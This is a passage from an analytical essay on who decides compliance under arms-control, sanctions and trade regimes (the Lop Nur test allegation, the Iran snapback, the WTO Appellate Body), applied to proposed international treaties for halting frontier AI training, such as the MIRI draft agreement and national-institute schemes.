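NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, did its own analysis and found a small signal from the region of Lop Nur, China's old test site, with strong compressional waves compared with its shear waves. Explosions can produce that pattern, but so can earthquakes, especially when the data come mainly from one good station, as they did here. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. Its seismologist Ben Dando told NPR (2026) that a natural event was still possible.

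The monitoring network might detect explosions below its official limit at a well-studied test site. Liang cites a 2020 report by Anna Péczeli and Bruce Goodwin, two experts at an American weapons laboratory, who wrote that comparisons with records of past tests at a known site may reveal new explosions of a few tons or less. Decoupling, however, makes explosions harder to detect. The US National Academies of Sciences estimated in a 2012 report that a cavity in rock could reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. At Lop Nur, where China tested in granite and other rock, an explosion of 300 tons might therefore look like one of roughly 8 to 15 tons. The academies also thought that a tester could not be sure in advance how well the cavity would work.

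The public evidence fits either a hidden test or a small earthquake. The United States may have secret evidence that would settle the question, since its 2025 report mentions classified annexes. But it has not explained why its public reports between 2020 and 2025 contained no finding that the event was a test, or what changed by February 2026.

China called the accusation groundless. Its ambassador in Geneva, Shen Jian, said it was "merely a pretext" for new American tests (Newsday) and that China had never violated the treaty (Associated Press' *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026)). The timing gave him some reason for suspicion. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with others, and DiNanno brought up the alleged Chinese test while explaining that order. Yeaw later argued that a country that kept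 strictly to zero yield while its rivals tested would be at an "intolerable disadvantage" (The Washington Times, 2026). The accusation could still be true, but the American motive for making it is a reason to want the evidence.

### Who draws the conclusion from the data?

Floyd's organisation never ruled on whether China had tested, and the treaty does not give its data centre that job. Paragraph 18 of the monitoring protocol leaves "final judgements with regard to the nature of any event" to the states. The centre may run its standard filters to pick out events that look like earthquakes or mining blasts. If a government wants different filters, the centre will apply those too, but the result counts as that government's product. Two governments can therefore have different filters applied to data from the same tremor, and each can announce its own result.

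Floyd (2026) said in a Geneva speech on 23 February, *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*, that with today's technology his monitors cannot determine the origin of everything they record. He added that the monitoring network is only one of the treaty's four tools. The other three are confidence-building measures, a consultation and clarification procedure, and on-site inspections, and states cannot formally use them until the treaty enters into force.

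If the treaty had been in force in June 2020, the United States could have asked China for an explanation and received one within 48 hours. It could also have requested an inspection. The treaty's 51-state Executive Council would have had 96 hours to decide, and approval would have required at least 30 votes. If the council had approved, inspectors from other countries would have arrived within six days of the request. They could have looked for radioactive gases or fresh tunnels, which seismometers cannot detect.

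Even this procedure might have had trouble with the Lop Nur events. An inspection area may not extend more than 50 kilometres in any direction, and the coordinates the CTBTO published for the two events are nearly 60 kilometres apart. No state has to accept two inspections at once, so if those coordinates were right, the council would have had to choose where to look first. After the inspection, the council would review the findings and address whether China had broken the treaty, but its members are governments and could still interpret the same report differently.

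A halt treaty might have a similar technical agency. Suppose it tested a Chinese system on 24-hour software tasks and reported a success rate of 47 percent, with a plausible range from 38 to 56. The invented clause requires a halt at 50 percent, so American officials could cite the top of the range to argue that a halt was required, while Chinese officials could cite the 47 percent estimate to argue that it wasn't. Neither would be misreporting the agency's result. The agency would have narrowed the disagreement considerably, because nobody could honestly claim a rate of 10 or 90 percent. But the treaty would still need a rule on how to treat the uncertainty, and somebody with authority to apply it.

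Governments can also dismiss the agency when they dislike its answer. Yeaw responded to Floyd's statements by saying that Floyd should "reassess priorities" if his staff could not notice low-yield tests, according to ARY News' *US ready to carry out low-yield nuclear tests*. This was a little unfair, since the states that designed the network chose its size and kept its inspection powers from taking effect. The United States is one of those states, and the treaty still needs its ratification.

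Better instruments would shrink the range in which such disputes can arise. On 30 September 2026 the US Energy Department said it had conducted an underground experiment to improve its detection of low-yield nuclear explosions (*US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*, The Straits Times, 2026). It described the blast as chemical and non-nuclear. Other governments cannot reliably tell a contained chemical explosion from a small nuclear one by seismic waves alone, so they largely had to take the department's word.

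## Does setting up an agreed body end the problem?

A treaty can give an agreed body more power than the test-ban treaty gives its data centre. The UN Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every member state, and the WTO used to have an appeal court whose rulings the losing country could not block. Governments accepted both bodies in advance, but in recent years they have gone back to judging for themselves, because they disagreed about whether the Council's sanctions were in force and one government kept the appeal court from sitting.

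### Sanctions that return unless the Council stops them

In July 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), was a political arrangement between Iran, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, Germany and the European Union. Six days later the Council endorsed it in *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, which also ended the Council's earlier sanctions once inspectors had confirmed Iran's first steps.

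The other governments wanted a way to restore the sanctions if Iran cheated. Normally the Council needs nine of its fifteen votes to impose sanctions, and any permanent member can veto them, so Russia or China could have protected Iran. Paragraphs 11 and 12 of the resolution avoid this with a procedure that diplomats call snapback:

1. A "JCPOA participant State" notifies the Council of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance" of the deal.
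2. The Council has thirty days to vote on a draft resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted. If no member submits one within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
3. If the Council does not adopt the draft, the old sanctions return at midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

A veto therefore works in favour of sanctions. Britain alone, for example, could restore them by giving notice and then vetoing the draft resolution that would keep them lifted.

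The word "believes" makes the first step self-judging, much like "considers" in the trade rules. The Council votes only on whether relief should continue, so it never has to find that Iran broke the deal. But a state's belief does not settle whether it is a "participant", and the resolution names nobody to decide that.

Under paragraph 8, the whole resolution would end on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal's formal adoption, and the Council would close its file on Iran. Under paragraph 9, this would not happen if the sanctions had already returned. A valid notice in time would therefore keep the file open indefinitely, but with an invalid one it would still close on that date.

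### The American attempt of 2020

President Trump took the United States out of the JCPOA in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. In August 2020 his secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, nevertheless notified the Council that Iran was in significant non-performance.

In a legal memorandum that the United Nations (2020) circulated, the United States argued that leaving the deal had affected only a non-binding political arrangement. It said its withdrawal could not alter a Council resolution, which gave "the United States" a fixed right to start the procedure. The resolution's text offers some support for this argument, because paragraph 10 names the United States among the "JCPOA participants" and the Council had never amended the list.

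Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members objected. They argued mainly that a participant is a state that takes part, and that the United States had stopped doing so, since Trump's 2018 memorandum was titled "Ceasing U.S. Participation in the JCPOA". Russia also cited a 1971 ICJ opinion, under which a party that disowns its obligations cannot keep the rights that come with them. Britain, France and Germany shared many American worries about Iran but agreed that Washington no longer had standing.

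The majority had the better reading, because a list of names can simply identify who was in the deal when the Council adopted the resolution, and it would be odd to let a government abandon an agreement and then enforce it. But the American reading was not absurd, since the drafters could have written "current participants" and didn't.

The Council's presidents for August and September, Indonesia and Niger, declined to submit the draft that step two requires. The United States held that the sanctions would return anyway if the Council did nothing, and on 19 September it announced that they were back in force. Almost no other government applied them, and Secretary-General António Guterres said he would not revive the sanctions machinery while their status was uncertain. The Biden administration withdrew the notice in February 2021.

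The Council never formally ruled that the notice was void. Because the procedure would have been completed if the Council did nothing, members who wanted to stop it had to say that it had never begun, and each did so individually. The American claim failed because nearly every government judged it invalid.

### The European notice of 2025

Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in 2019. By mid-2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, although the deal allowed only 300 kilograms enriched to less than 4 percent. Governments hardly disputed these facts. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*, China said American pressure had left Iran "no choice but to scale back its compliance". Iran said it had not breached the deal, and had long maintained that the deal let it carry out fewer of its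 commitments once the United States left.

On 28 August 2025 Britain, France and Germany gave notice. Security Council Report (2025), an organisation that follows the Council's work, recorded that South Korea, as Council president, submitted the required draft on 8 September. On 19 September only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to keep the sanctions lifted. Nine members voted against and two abstained, so the draft failed without anyone needing to veto it.

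Russia and China then proposed extending the resolution by six months to leave time for talks. The Council rejected this a week later by the same count, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The thirty days ran out on the evening of 27 September, New York time. Russia's delegate had already stated his government's view: "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback."

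One of the reasons Russia, China and Iran gave was that the Europeans had skipped a step. In a letter that the United Nations (2025) circulated in August, Russia argued that the process starts with a referral under the JCPOA's own dispute procedure, which runs through a joint commission and the foreign ministers. According to the Secretary-General's report of December 2025, the Europeans replied that they had activated that procedure in January 2020. Their opponents denied that the Europeans had ever completed it. The JCPOA expects a complaining state to describe its good-faith efforts to exhaust the procedure, but the resolution only "encourages" participants to use it. Britain's delegate told the Council that paragraph 11 requires only a notification of what a participant believes, which is the more natural reading of the paragraph.

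Another objection concerned the Europeans' own conduct. Russia's delegate said they had "stripped themselves of the right" through chronic violations, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over 'Snapback' Sanctions*. In 2023, for instance, they had kept some sanctions that the deal scheduled for removal. France denied any violation. This objection resembles the 2020 argument but is weaker, because the three countries had never left the deal, and the resolution does not require a notifying state to have complied with it fully. If it did, Iran could answer any notice by accusing the state that sent it, and somebody would have to judge that accusation too.

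Finally, the three governments say that resolution 2231 expired on schedule on 18 October 2025, ending the Council's consideration of the Iranian nuclear issue. Iran's delegate repeated in October 2026 that it had ended for good on that date, according to the Egyptian news site Sada Elbalad. This argument depends on the other two. If the European notice was valid, the sanctions returned three weeks before the expiry date, and paragraph 9 prevented the resolution from expiring.

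The Europeans were probably right about the law. But the Council's votes in September 2025 were on whether to continue sanctions relief, and no court has considered the notice. Russia and China can therefore still say that no authority has rejected their reading.

### One Council, two views of the law

Most Council members, and Western governments generally, treat the sanctions as binding, but Russia and China do not. In a 2026 editorial by VOA, the US government's broadcaster, an American ambassador accused Russia of supplying attack helicopters to Iran that January in violation of resolution 1929, one of the resolutions the United States considers restored. In Russia's view, the resolution no longer existed, so supplying the helicopters would not have violated it.

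The disagreement has nearly stopped the work of the Council's sanctions committee, named after resolution 1737 of 2006. All fifteen Council members sit on the committee, and it decides by consensus. It has no chair, and by September 2026 it had not met in the year since its supposed revival, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*.

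The committee still handled a few requests in writing. By March it had received nine from governments seeking to exempt assets from the freeze, and it had objected to none of them. Each time, China and Russia, two of the committee's fifteen members, wrote to say that they did not recognise it or consider themselves bound, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026).

According to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast*, China and Russia opposed an American request in April to update the sanctions list. They also rejected the eight people the UN Secretariat had proposed for the panel of experts meant to investigate violations. Because the Council could not agree on a chair for the Iran committee, it could not agree on chairs for its other committees either.

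On 17 September 2026 the United States asked the Council to extend the panel's mandate for a year. Eleven members voted in favour, Russia and China vetoed the draft, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. The mandate lapsed ten days later, and the panel never had any members. Britain's ambassador said the sanctions themselves remained "fully in force" (The National, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran*, 2026). The committee has no fixed term, so the veto did not abolish it (The Citizen, *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly*).

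Under the 2015 arrangement, a veto could not stop sanctions from returning, but the Council still needed Russian and Chinese cooperation to administer them, including to appoint experts, choose a chair and update the sanctions list. A halt treaty could have the same weakness if it stopped training automatically but let any party block the appointment of inspectors.

By October the United States was seeking a new multinational body to monitor the sanctions, as Massoud (2026) reported in *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*. One model is the team that the United States and its allies formed after Russia ended UN monitoring of North Korea in 2024, according to The Siasat Daily's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions*. Such a team can publish evidence, but governments that dispute the sanctions are unlikely to accept its conclusions.

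### Who decides what the Council may decide?

Russia and China have also argued that the Council may no longer even discuss the matter. In March, June and October 2026, the members voted on whether to meet about it, and each time they approved the agenda by eleven votes to two, with two abstentions. The veto does not apply to procedural votes like these.

The ICJ explained the legal basis for this in its 1962 advisory opinion on *Certain Expenses of the United Nations*. The General Assembly had charged members for peacekeeping forces in the Middle East and the Congo. France and the Soviet Union refused to pay for some of these operations, arguing that the Assembly had exceeded its powers. The Court noted that governments drafting the UN Charter in 1945 had rejected proposals to give it the final say on the Charter's meaning. It concluded that each UN organ must, "in the first place at least",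 determine its own jurisdiction. The Court found, by nine votes to five, that the costs were proper expenses of the organisation.

The rule is practical, since an organ could do little if it had to stop whenever a member questioned its powers. But it lets the organ decide only "in the first place", not finally. The drafters had also recorded in 1945 that an organ's interpretation would have no binding force if it was "not generally acceptable". They did not specify how many objectors make an interpretation unacceptable, or who counts them.

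The Assembly accepted the Court's opinion, but the Soviet Union and France still didn't pay. Under Article 19 of the Charter, a member two years behind on its contributions loses its vote in the Assembly. By late 1964 this applied to the Soviet Union, and the United States wanted the Assembly to enforce it. The Soviet Union threatened to leave. The Assembly avoided voting for almost the entire session so that it wouldn't have to decide whether the Soviet vote counted. In August 1965 the United States gave up on enforcement and said it reserved the same freedom to refuse payment. Even after the Assembly had determined its own powers and the world's highest court had agreed, a sufficiently important member could keep acting on its own interpretation.

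The procedural votes on Iran have had a similarly limited effect, allowing the Council to meet and hear reports. China accepts that valid Council decisions bind it but denies that the old sanctions decisions are in force, and a vote on the agenda does not settle that dispute. The General Assembly could ask the ICJ for an opinion on the snapback, but the opinion would be advisory, like the court's 1962 opinion.

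### Appeals to a court with no judges

The WTO went further than the Security Council in taking judgement away from its members. In a trade dispute, a panel finds the facts, interprets the agreements and issues a report. The members then adopt the report, which makes it binding, unless they all agree not to. That practically never happens, because the winner would have to agree to reject a ruling in its own favour.

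But a losing country may appeal first, and the members cannot adopt the report until the appeal is over. Appeals go to the Appellate Body, which should have seven members and needs three to hear a case. Appointments require consensus, and the United States has blocked all of them since 2017. In December 2019 the Appellate Body fell to one member. Because it can no longer hear cases, a country that loses before a panel can block the report by appealing "into the void", as trade lawyers call it. The United States did this over its steel and aluminium tariffs.

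The United States says the Appellate Body exceeded its authority. METI, Japan's trade ministry, lists five US complaints, including that the judges missed the 90-day deadline for appeals, kept working on cases after their terms ended, and treated their own earlier reports as precedent. Some of this is fair, since the deadline was in the text members had agreed to. But the United States never had to persuade anyone that the judges had broken the rules, because it could stop the Appellate Body by withholding its consent to new judges.

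By April 2025, losing parties had appealed 32 panel reports to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had no members to hear them (Wikipedia, *Appellate Body*, citing the WTO). In January 2026, a panel found that American tax credits favouring domestic products broke WTO rules (Naidu 2026, *Into the Void*). In February, the United States blocked for the 95th time a proposal by 130 countries to fill the Appellate Body's seats, and appealed the tax credit ruling to that body while it was still empty (Kanth 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*).

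Countries that win a dispute now have a reason to act on their own judgement too, because they cannot get the WTO's authorization to retaliate while a report is stuck on appeal. In 2021 the European Union gave itself the legal power to retaliate anyway against a country that appeals a panel report when no appeal can be heard and refuses arbitration. The EU would decide alone to respond, but it would at least have an independent panel's findings to rely on.

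In March 2020 the EU and 15 other members agreed on a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, under which arbitrators hear appeals in disputes between participants and issue binding awards. China belongs to it, and Britain and others have joined since. IISD's *Unappealable but not Unappealing* describes the first case decided under the arrangement, an EU complaint about Colombian duties on frozen fries. In 2025 arbitrators also decided an appeal between the EU and China over patent lawsuits.

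The arrangement covers only disputes between its members, and the United States and India have stayed out. According to a 2026 guest post, *The WTO's Tale of Two Dispute Systems*, the United States thinks it repeats the overreach of the old court, while India argues that an arrangement among only willing states undermines decision by consensus. A losing government outside the arrangement can also choose not to appeal. *Appeals after the Appellate Body* (Pahis 2024) includes such cases in a survey of the years 2020 to 2022, so not every losing government that could block a ruling by appealing to the defunct court does so.

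### Facts, law or neither

These bodies had different jobs, so governments disputed different things. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, mainly establishes facts. A WTO panel decides both the facts and the law. Under resolution 2231 the Security Council decided neither, because the process started when a participant believed that another had seriously breached its commitments and ended with a failed vote.

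A fact-finding body depends on access. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors from Iran in June 2025, after Israel and the United States had begun attacking Iranian nuclear sites. On 27 October 2026, IAEA head Rafael Grossi told the Council that Iran still had not let the agency verify its 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Inspectors were working only at the Bushehr power plant. *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access to verify* (News, 2026) also reports that the agency drew conclusions about 179 states the year before. Most governments accept its inspections most of the time. The difficult cases are those where a government thinks it has a great deal to lose, which would probably include any country close to an AI threshold.

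Even a clear finding may not settle the legal dispute. In September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to refer Iran to the Security Council for breaking its inspection obligations. China and Russia voted against the referral, and about a week later they vetoed the extension of the panel of experts. They argued that the sanctions had lapsed, so they did not need to claim that Iran had stayed within its old limits.

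When a body decides both facts and law, a losing government has fewer ways to defend its conduct, so it has more reason to challenge the body's authority to rule. Under a halt treaty, Chinese officials might accept that a system had passed the threshold and that "training" included refinement. They could still say that the American complaint was void because American developers had broken the halt first, or that the council had voted without a properly appointed chair. If the treaty did not say who rules on such objections, China would decide them for itself.

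## Who decides under existing and proposed AI halt conditions?

Some of the texts written for AI so far name a body to decide whether development must stop, but the most detailed draft lets the United States or China block a finding against itself. Others leave the decision to each government or its own agency.

### The moratorium clause in the European convention

The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* is the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The Council, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened it for signature on 5 September 2024. Article 16(4) requires each party to assess the need for a moratorium, a ban or other measures on certain uses of AI where "it considers" those uses incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

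The words "it considers" make this a self-judging clause, like the security exception in trade law. A government has to assess the need for a ban only if it considers a use incompatible, and it may then decide that no ban is needed. CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) summarises the duty as covering uses whose risks "may be incompatible with human rights standards". That sounds like an objective test because the summary omits that each government makes this judgement itself.

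The clause would hardly apply to a frontier training run anyway, because it concerns uses of AI. Article 3 of the convention excludes national defence and lets parties exempt work that protects their national security. It also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A party may either apply the convention's obligations directly to private companies or take other measures to comply. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) adds that the convention does not expressly regulate the economic and market aspects of AI.

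Article 1 of the Council of Europe's AI convention provides for a "follow-up mechanism", which consists mainly of a Conference of the Parties. Its members can recommend how to interpret and apply the convention and help governments settle disputes amicably, but they cannot order a moratorium. Parties that disagree must negotiate or choose some other peaceful means, so a government can reject a recommendation and keep its own view. Each party must also report to the Conference within two years of joining, which at least lets the others question what it reports.

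The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe members. The signatories include the European Union, the United States, Israel, Japan and Canada, according to the Greek news site Newsbeast, but signing does not make a state a party. The European Parliament has voted 455 to 101, with 74 abstentions, for the EU to join. The Ukrainian legal news site Sud.ua reported that the EU's member governments still had to give final approval. When North Macedonia signed, its justice ministry still had to do a legal analysis before ratification, according to the local news site Meta.mk. China took no part in the negotiations.

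### A ban run by a council of two

A far more ambitious text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that thinks superintelligent AI built with present methods would probably cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a fifteen-article agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. They republished it in the proceedings of an AI safety conference in July 2026. They accept that the political will for it does not yet exist.

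The draft's main limits apply as soon as it enters into force, whether or not any system has shown a dangerous ability. The drafters would have preferred to limit capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict what a system will be able to do before training it, so they limit the computation used in training instead. They measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic steps. The draft forbids training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, requires approval for training between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, and leaves smaller runs unrestricted. For models that already exist, it forbids further training above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the frontier in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, so the ban would have covered it.

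Careful definitions leave governments less to interpret. A "training run" includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which rules out the narrow reading that Beijing could adopt under the invented halt clause. If two ways of counting FLOP give different totals, the higher one applies. Anyone who trains above the limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, so an accuser doesn't need to prove intent. The Geneva Protocol of 1924 used presumptions about aggression for much the same reason.

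Two bodies run the agreement. The Executive Council initially has two members, the United States and China, and takes all "proactive" decisions by consensus. The Coalition Technical Body, led by a Director-General whom the Council appoints and can recall, proposes changes to the thresholds and technical definitions. Each Council member can veto the Technical Body's decisions.

The Director-General can change a threshold at once if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. If the Director-General lowered the limit after an alarming discovery, either the United States or China could therefore restore the old limit a month later by refusing to approve the new one. Snapback worked the other way, since deadlock in the Security Council brought back the sanctions on Iran. It isn't clear whether either country could veto the change sooner,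 because one paragraph keeps emergency changes in effect for thirty days while another gives each Council member a general veto over the Technical Body.

Other countries can join but get no vote on the Council. The Council can ignore any amendments they recommend, while its own proposals take effect once its members agree. An authentic interpretation normally requires the agreement of all the parties, but here two governments could rewrite the text for everyone. Small states might accept this in return for access to chips, though it is a lot to ask.

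### Permission to train and accusations of cheating

The draft handles disagreement rather well for runs that need approval. A developer must submit its code, its data and an estimate of the computation, and inspectors from the United States and China, both present at the site, must then approve the run in writing. Either can refuse. They also check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. If an American company plans a run of 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and the Chinese inspector thinks one of its methods is not on the list, the run does not start, and nobody has to establish whether the inspector is right.

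Once a run is under way, the Technical Body can pause it if monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". This is the draft's only halt condition based on what a system can do, and its wording is much vaguer than the numerical limits. The Technical Body judges whether the condition is met, but the government whose company is training the model could use its veto if it sits on the Council.

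Accusations of secret training are harder to settle. Suppose American intelligence finds signs of a large unreported training run in western China. Under Article XI, the United States notifies China, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain. If the explanation is unconvincing, the United States can ask the Council for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. China would have to give access within 24 hours of the Council's decision. But the Council decides by consensus and China is one of its two members, so it could block the inspection. Even if China agreed to the visit, the inspectors would need its approval.

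MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter guide to the draft from May 2026, says that the Council may serve as a "neutral arbitrator" in disputes. It could do so between, say, Brazil and India, but in a dispute between the United States and China, the only two judges would be the accuser and the accused. Excluding both, as the Permanent Court did with the disputing states in the Mosul case, would leave no one to decide, and excluding only the accused would let the accuser decide alone.

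The consensus rule has a small gap, because it covers "proactive" decisions and the draft does not define "proactive". The United States might argue that finding a past violation is reactive and doesn't need consensus. That argument would be awkward, since the draft gives the Council no other voting rule and a one-to-one vote would not decide the question.

The draft is more explicit about who interprets its rules on research. Each party sends a representative to a Research Controls division, which will "interpret and clarify" which research the parties must monitor and which they must ban. Governments, companies and researchers can ask the division where the boundary lies. Few of the treaties discussed so far give a standing body such a clear mandate to interpret their terms. But the draft does not specify how the representatives reach a decision, and changes to the categories still have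 to go through the procedure with the veto.

Scher and colleagues do not expect Washington and Beijing to rely much on shared organs. They have each country run its own verification effort with its intelligence services, and they require the Technical Body to pass everything it receives to both countries unfiltered. The two governments would therefore judge each other using a large amount of shared evidence. That is an improvement on the dispute over Lop Nur, although each country would presumably still withhold some of its own intelligence.

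### Acting on "credible evidence"

If the Council is deadlocked, a government can turn to Article XII. Any party may take necessary and proportionate "Protective Actions", up to and including military force, if there is "credible evidence" that a state or anyone else is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or is about to. That party should normally try measures such as sanctions first, and must explain publicly what it is targeting and when it will stop. The article applies to countries that never joined as well as to parties.

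The wording is objective because it requires a party to have credible evidence, not just its own belief, so a tribunal could in principle find that the evidence was poor. But the draft has no tribunal. The Council reviews each action afterwards and would need consensus to condemn one. If the United States acted against a Chinese facility, it could block a finding that it had acted wrongly, and China could block a finding that it had acted properly. The parties promise not to treat "measured" actions as provocations or retaliate for them, but China would be very unlikely to agree that the action was measured.

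The Locarno treaty also combined urgent action with later review, but the League Council could find a breach even if Germany voted against the finding. A council with only two members could not find either one in breach over that member's objection.

The legal basis for Article XII is also doubtful. Its drafters rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter and say that the speed of the threat may require acting first. Article 51 refers to an armed attack, and a training run is not obviously one. The Charter also prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it, so the parties cannot simply authorise force among themselves. A country outside the agreement has not consented to the article at all. The drafters concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. They set the short deadlines in the hope that governments would wait for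 a ruling before acting.

A state judges for itself whether it has grounds to withdraw, but it then loses much of its freedom to act. The withdrawal clause copies the self-judging wording of the Non-Proliferation Treaty but requires twelve months' notice instead of three. During that year, the state must remove its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment from its territory or make them permanently unusable, under the supervision of the Technical Body and the Council. After it leaves, other governments may still act against it under Article XII. But a state angry enough to withdraw may well refuse to give up its chips. The drafters cite North Korea, which left the nuclear treaty and put up with the sanctions.

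### Fifteen votes instead of two

A related draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has nearly the same articles but a different council. Its fifteen members would be the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten states elected by all the parties. Most decisions, including those on inspections and violations, would need only a majority. If China were accused of a violation, it could vote, but eight other members could outvote it.

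This is much closer to a neutral body, and the legal position after a vote would be clearer. An outvoted government could not easily claim that its own reading was as good as the council's, because it had agreed to let the council decide. A great power might still not comply. Russia and China rejected the return of the Iran sanctions after losing the vote in the Security Council. Scher and colleagues chose two members instead, arguing that any agreement depends on the United States and China and that fewer members can change the rules faster.

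The two drafts also differ on what happens if nobody decides. In the book's version, a developer may begin a medium-sized run if the international agency has not replied within thirty days, although the agency can give itself more time. In the MIRI version, no reply counts as a refusal. That rule is safer for a halt, but it would let one country delay the other's permitted research for commercial reasons.

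Even with the larger council, national governments would keep some role in judging violations. If the agency decides that a declared run violates the treaty, it must give all the parties enough information "to determine whether a violation occurred". Each government would then examine the evidence itself, as governments do with data from the test-ban monitors.

### National institutes as judges

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty with a halt condition. Developers could train above a compute threshold only under supervision, and they would have to pause if a model posed an unacceptable risk. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that several countries have created to test advanced models, would set the threshold, decide how to calculate it, and inspect models during development. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable,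 the states would have to ensure that the developer paused.

The earlier proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review set the compute threshold anywhere from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. In domestic law, a single official or agency can revise such a number, as the EU's AI Office may for the European AI Act. The proposed network has no comparable authority, and the recommendations include no voting rule for it.

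The treaty puts the burden of proof on the developer, because the institutes must be "convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk. Doubt would therefore count in favour of a pause. This is sensible, since Britain's institute has said that current tests cannot certify a system as safe. But if the British institute has doubts about an American model and the American institute has none, the treaty does not settle whose view counts.

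In practice, the American institute would probably decide. The most revealing tests need access to a model's inner workings, and according to Scholefield and colleagues, an institute may be able to run these only on models from its own country. They suggest that the other institutes would have to recognise its results. China had no official national institute when they wrote, although five Chinese organisations together did similar work. Each country's finding about its own developers would come from an agency of its own government, and that government can change the agency's task. In 2025 the United States renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

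The proposal leaves enforcement to the states and has no procedure for disputes. It suggests that an international institution could carry out inspections to reduce suspicion, which would help establish the facts. But a government that accepted the inspectors' report could still say that the risk was acceptable, because "unacceptable risk" is a judgment about values as well as evidence. A country that felt it was falling behind might accept more risk than its rivals.

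Robert Trager and colleagues propose a different arrangement, in which an international organisation certifies whole countries rather than models. Certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. A government denied certification could dispute the finding, but it would still lose this trade as long as certified countries enforced the restrictions.

### Every state judging its rivals

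In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang leave the decision to halt a project to individual states rather than an agreed body. They argue that no great power would let a rival gain lasting dominance through AI, and that each would disable a project it saw as a bid for such dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. Governments are supposed to refrain from starting such projects for fear of losing them.

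Under this kind of deterrence, a government's opinion of its own project hardly matters. Even if Chinese officials were certain that their developers were well below any dangerous level, they would have to stop where they thought American officials would become alarmed. The Lake Lanoux award lets an accused state carry on during a dispute, and deterrence is meant to remove that freedom. Because it does so by threat rather than by law, a government that misjudged its rival could not cite a treaty as an excuse.

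Critics have focused on the evidence states would have to act on. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states would find it harder to observe one another's progress than the strategy assumes. A government could miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one. This objection is strong, because satellites can detect far less about algorithms and test results than about missile silos. It also applies to Article XII of the MIRI draft, although the parties to that agreement would at least have declared their chips and received the same monitoring data.

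### The commitments of 2026

Governments and companies made several political commitments on AI in 2026, but none gives a neutral body the power to order a halt. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and unenforceable in court. Even if an auditor found that a company had ignored its own safety threshold, the company would still decide whether to stop.

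Four days earlier, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, with the next exchange due by November. Washington said both sides had agreed to the term, but China's statement, published a day later, used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". A halt treaty would probably depend on the word "superintelligence", though the difference in names may only reflect diplomatic preference. The channel could still be useful because it lets officials who see something alarming ask about it before they act, but it does not oblige either government to accept the answer.

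The United Nations has an international scientific panel on AI, which governments promised in the Global Digital Compact of 2024 and the General Assembly created in August 2025. Its forty experts serve in a personal capacity and publish a yearly report on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI outside the military field. The Assembly asked for reports that are relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive". The panel could report that AI systems in general were approaching a dangerous ability, and governments would find that harder to dismiss than a rival's accusation. It has no mandate to inspect a particular company's model or to tell a country to stop training.

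### The texts side by side

The MIRI draft has two rows below because its rules for permission and for accusations lead to opposite results when governments disagree.

| Text | Trigger | Who finds the facts | Who reads the words | What happens on disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
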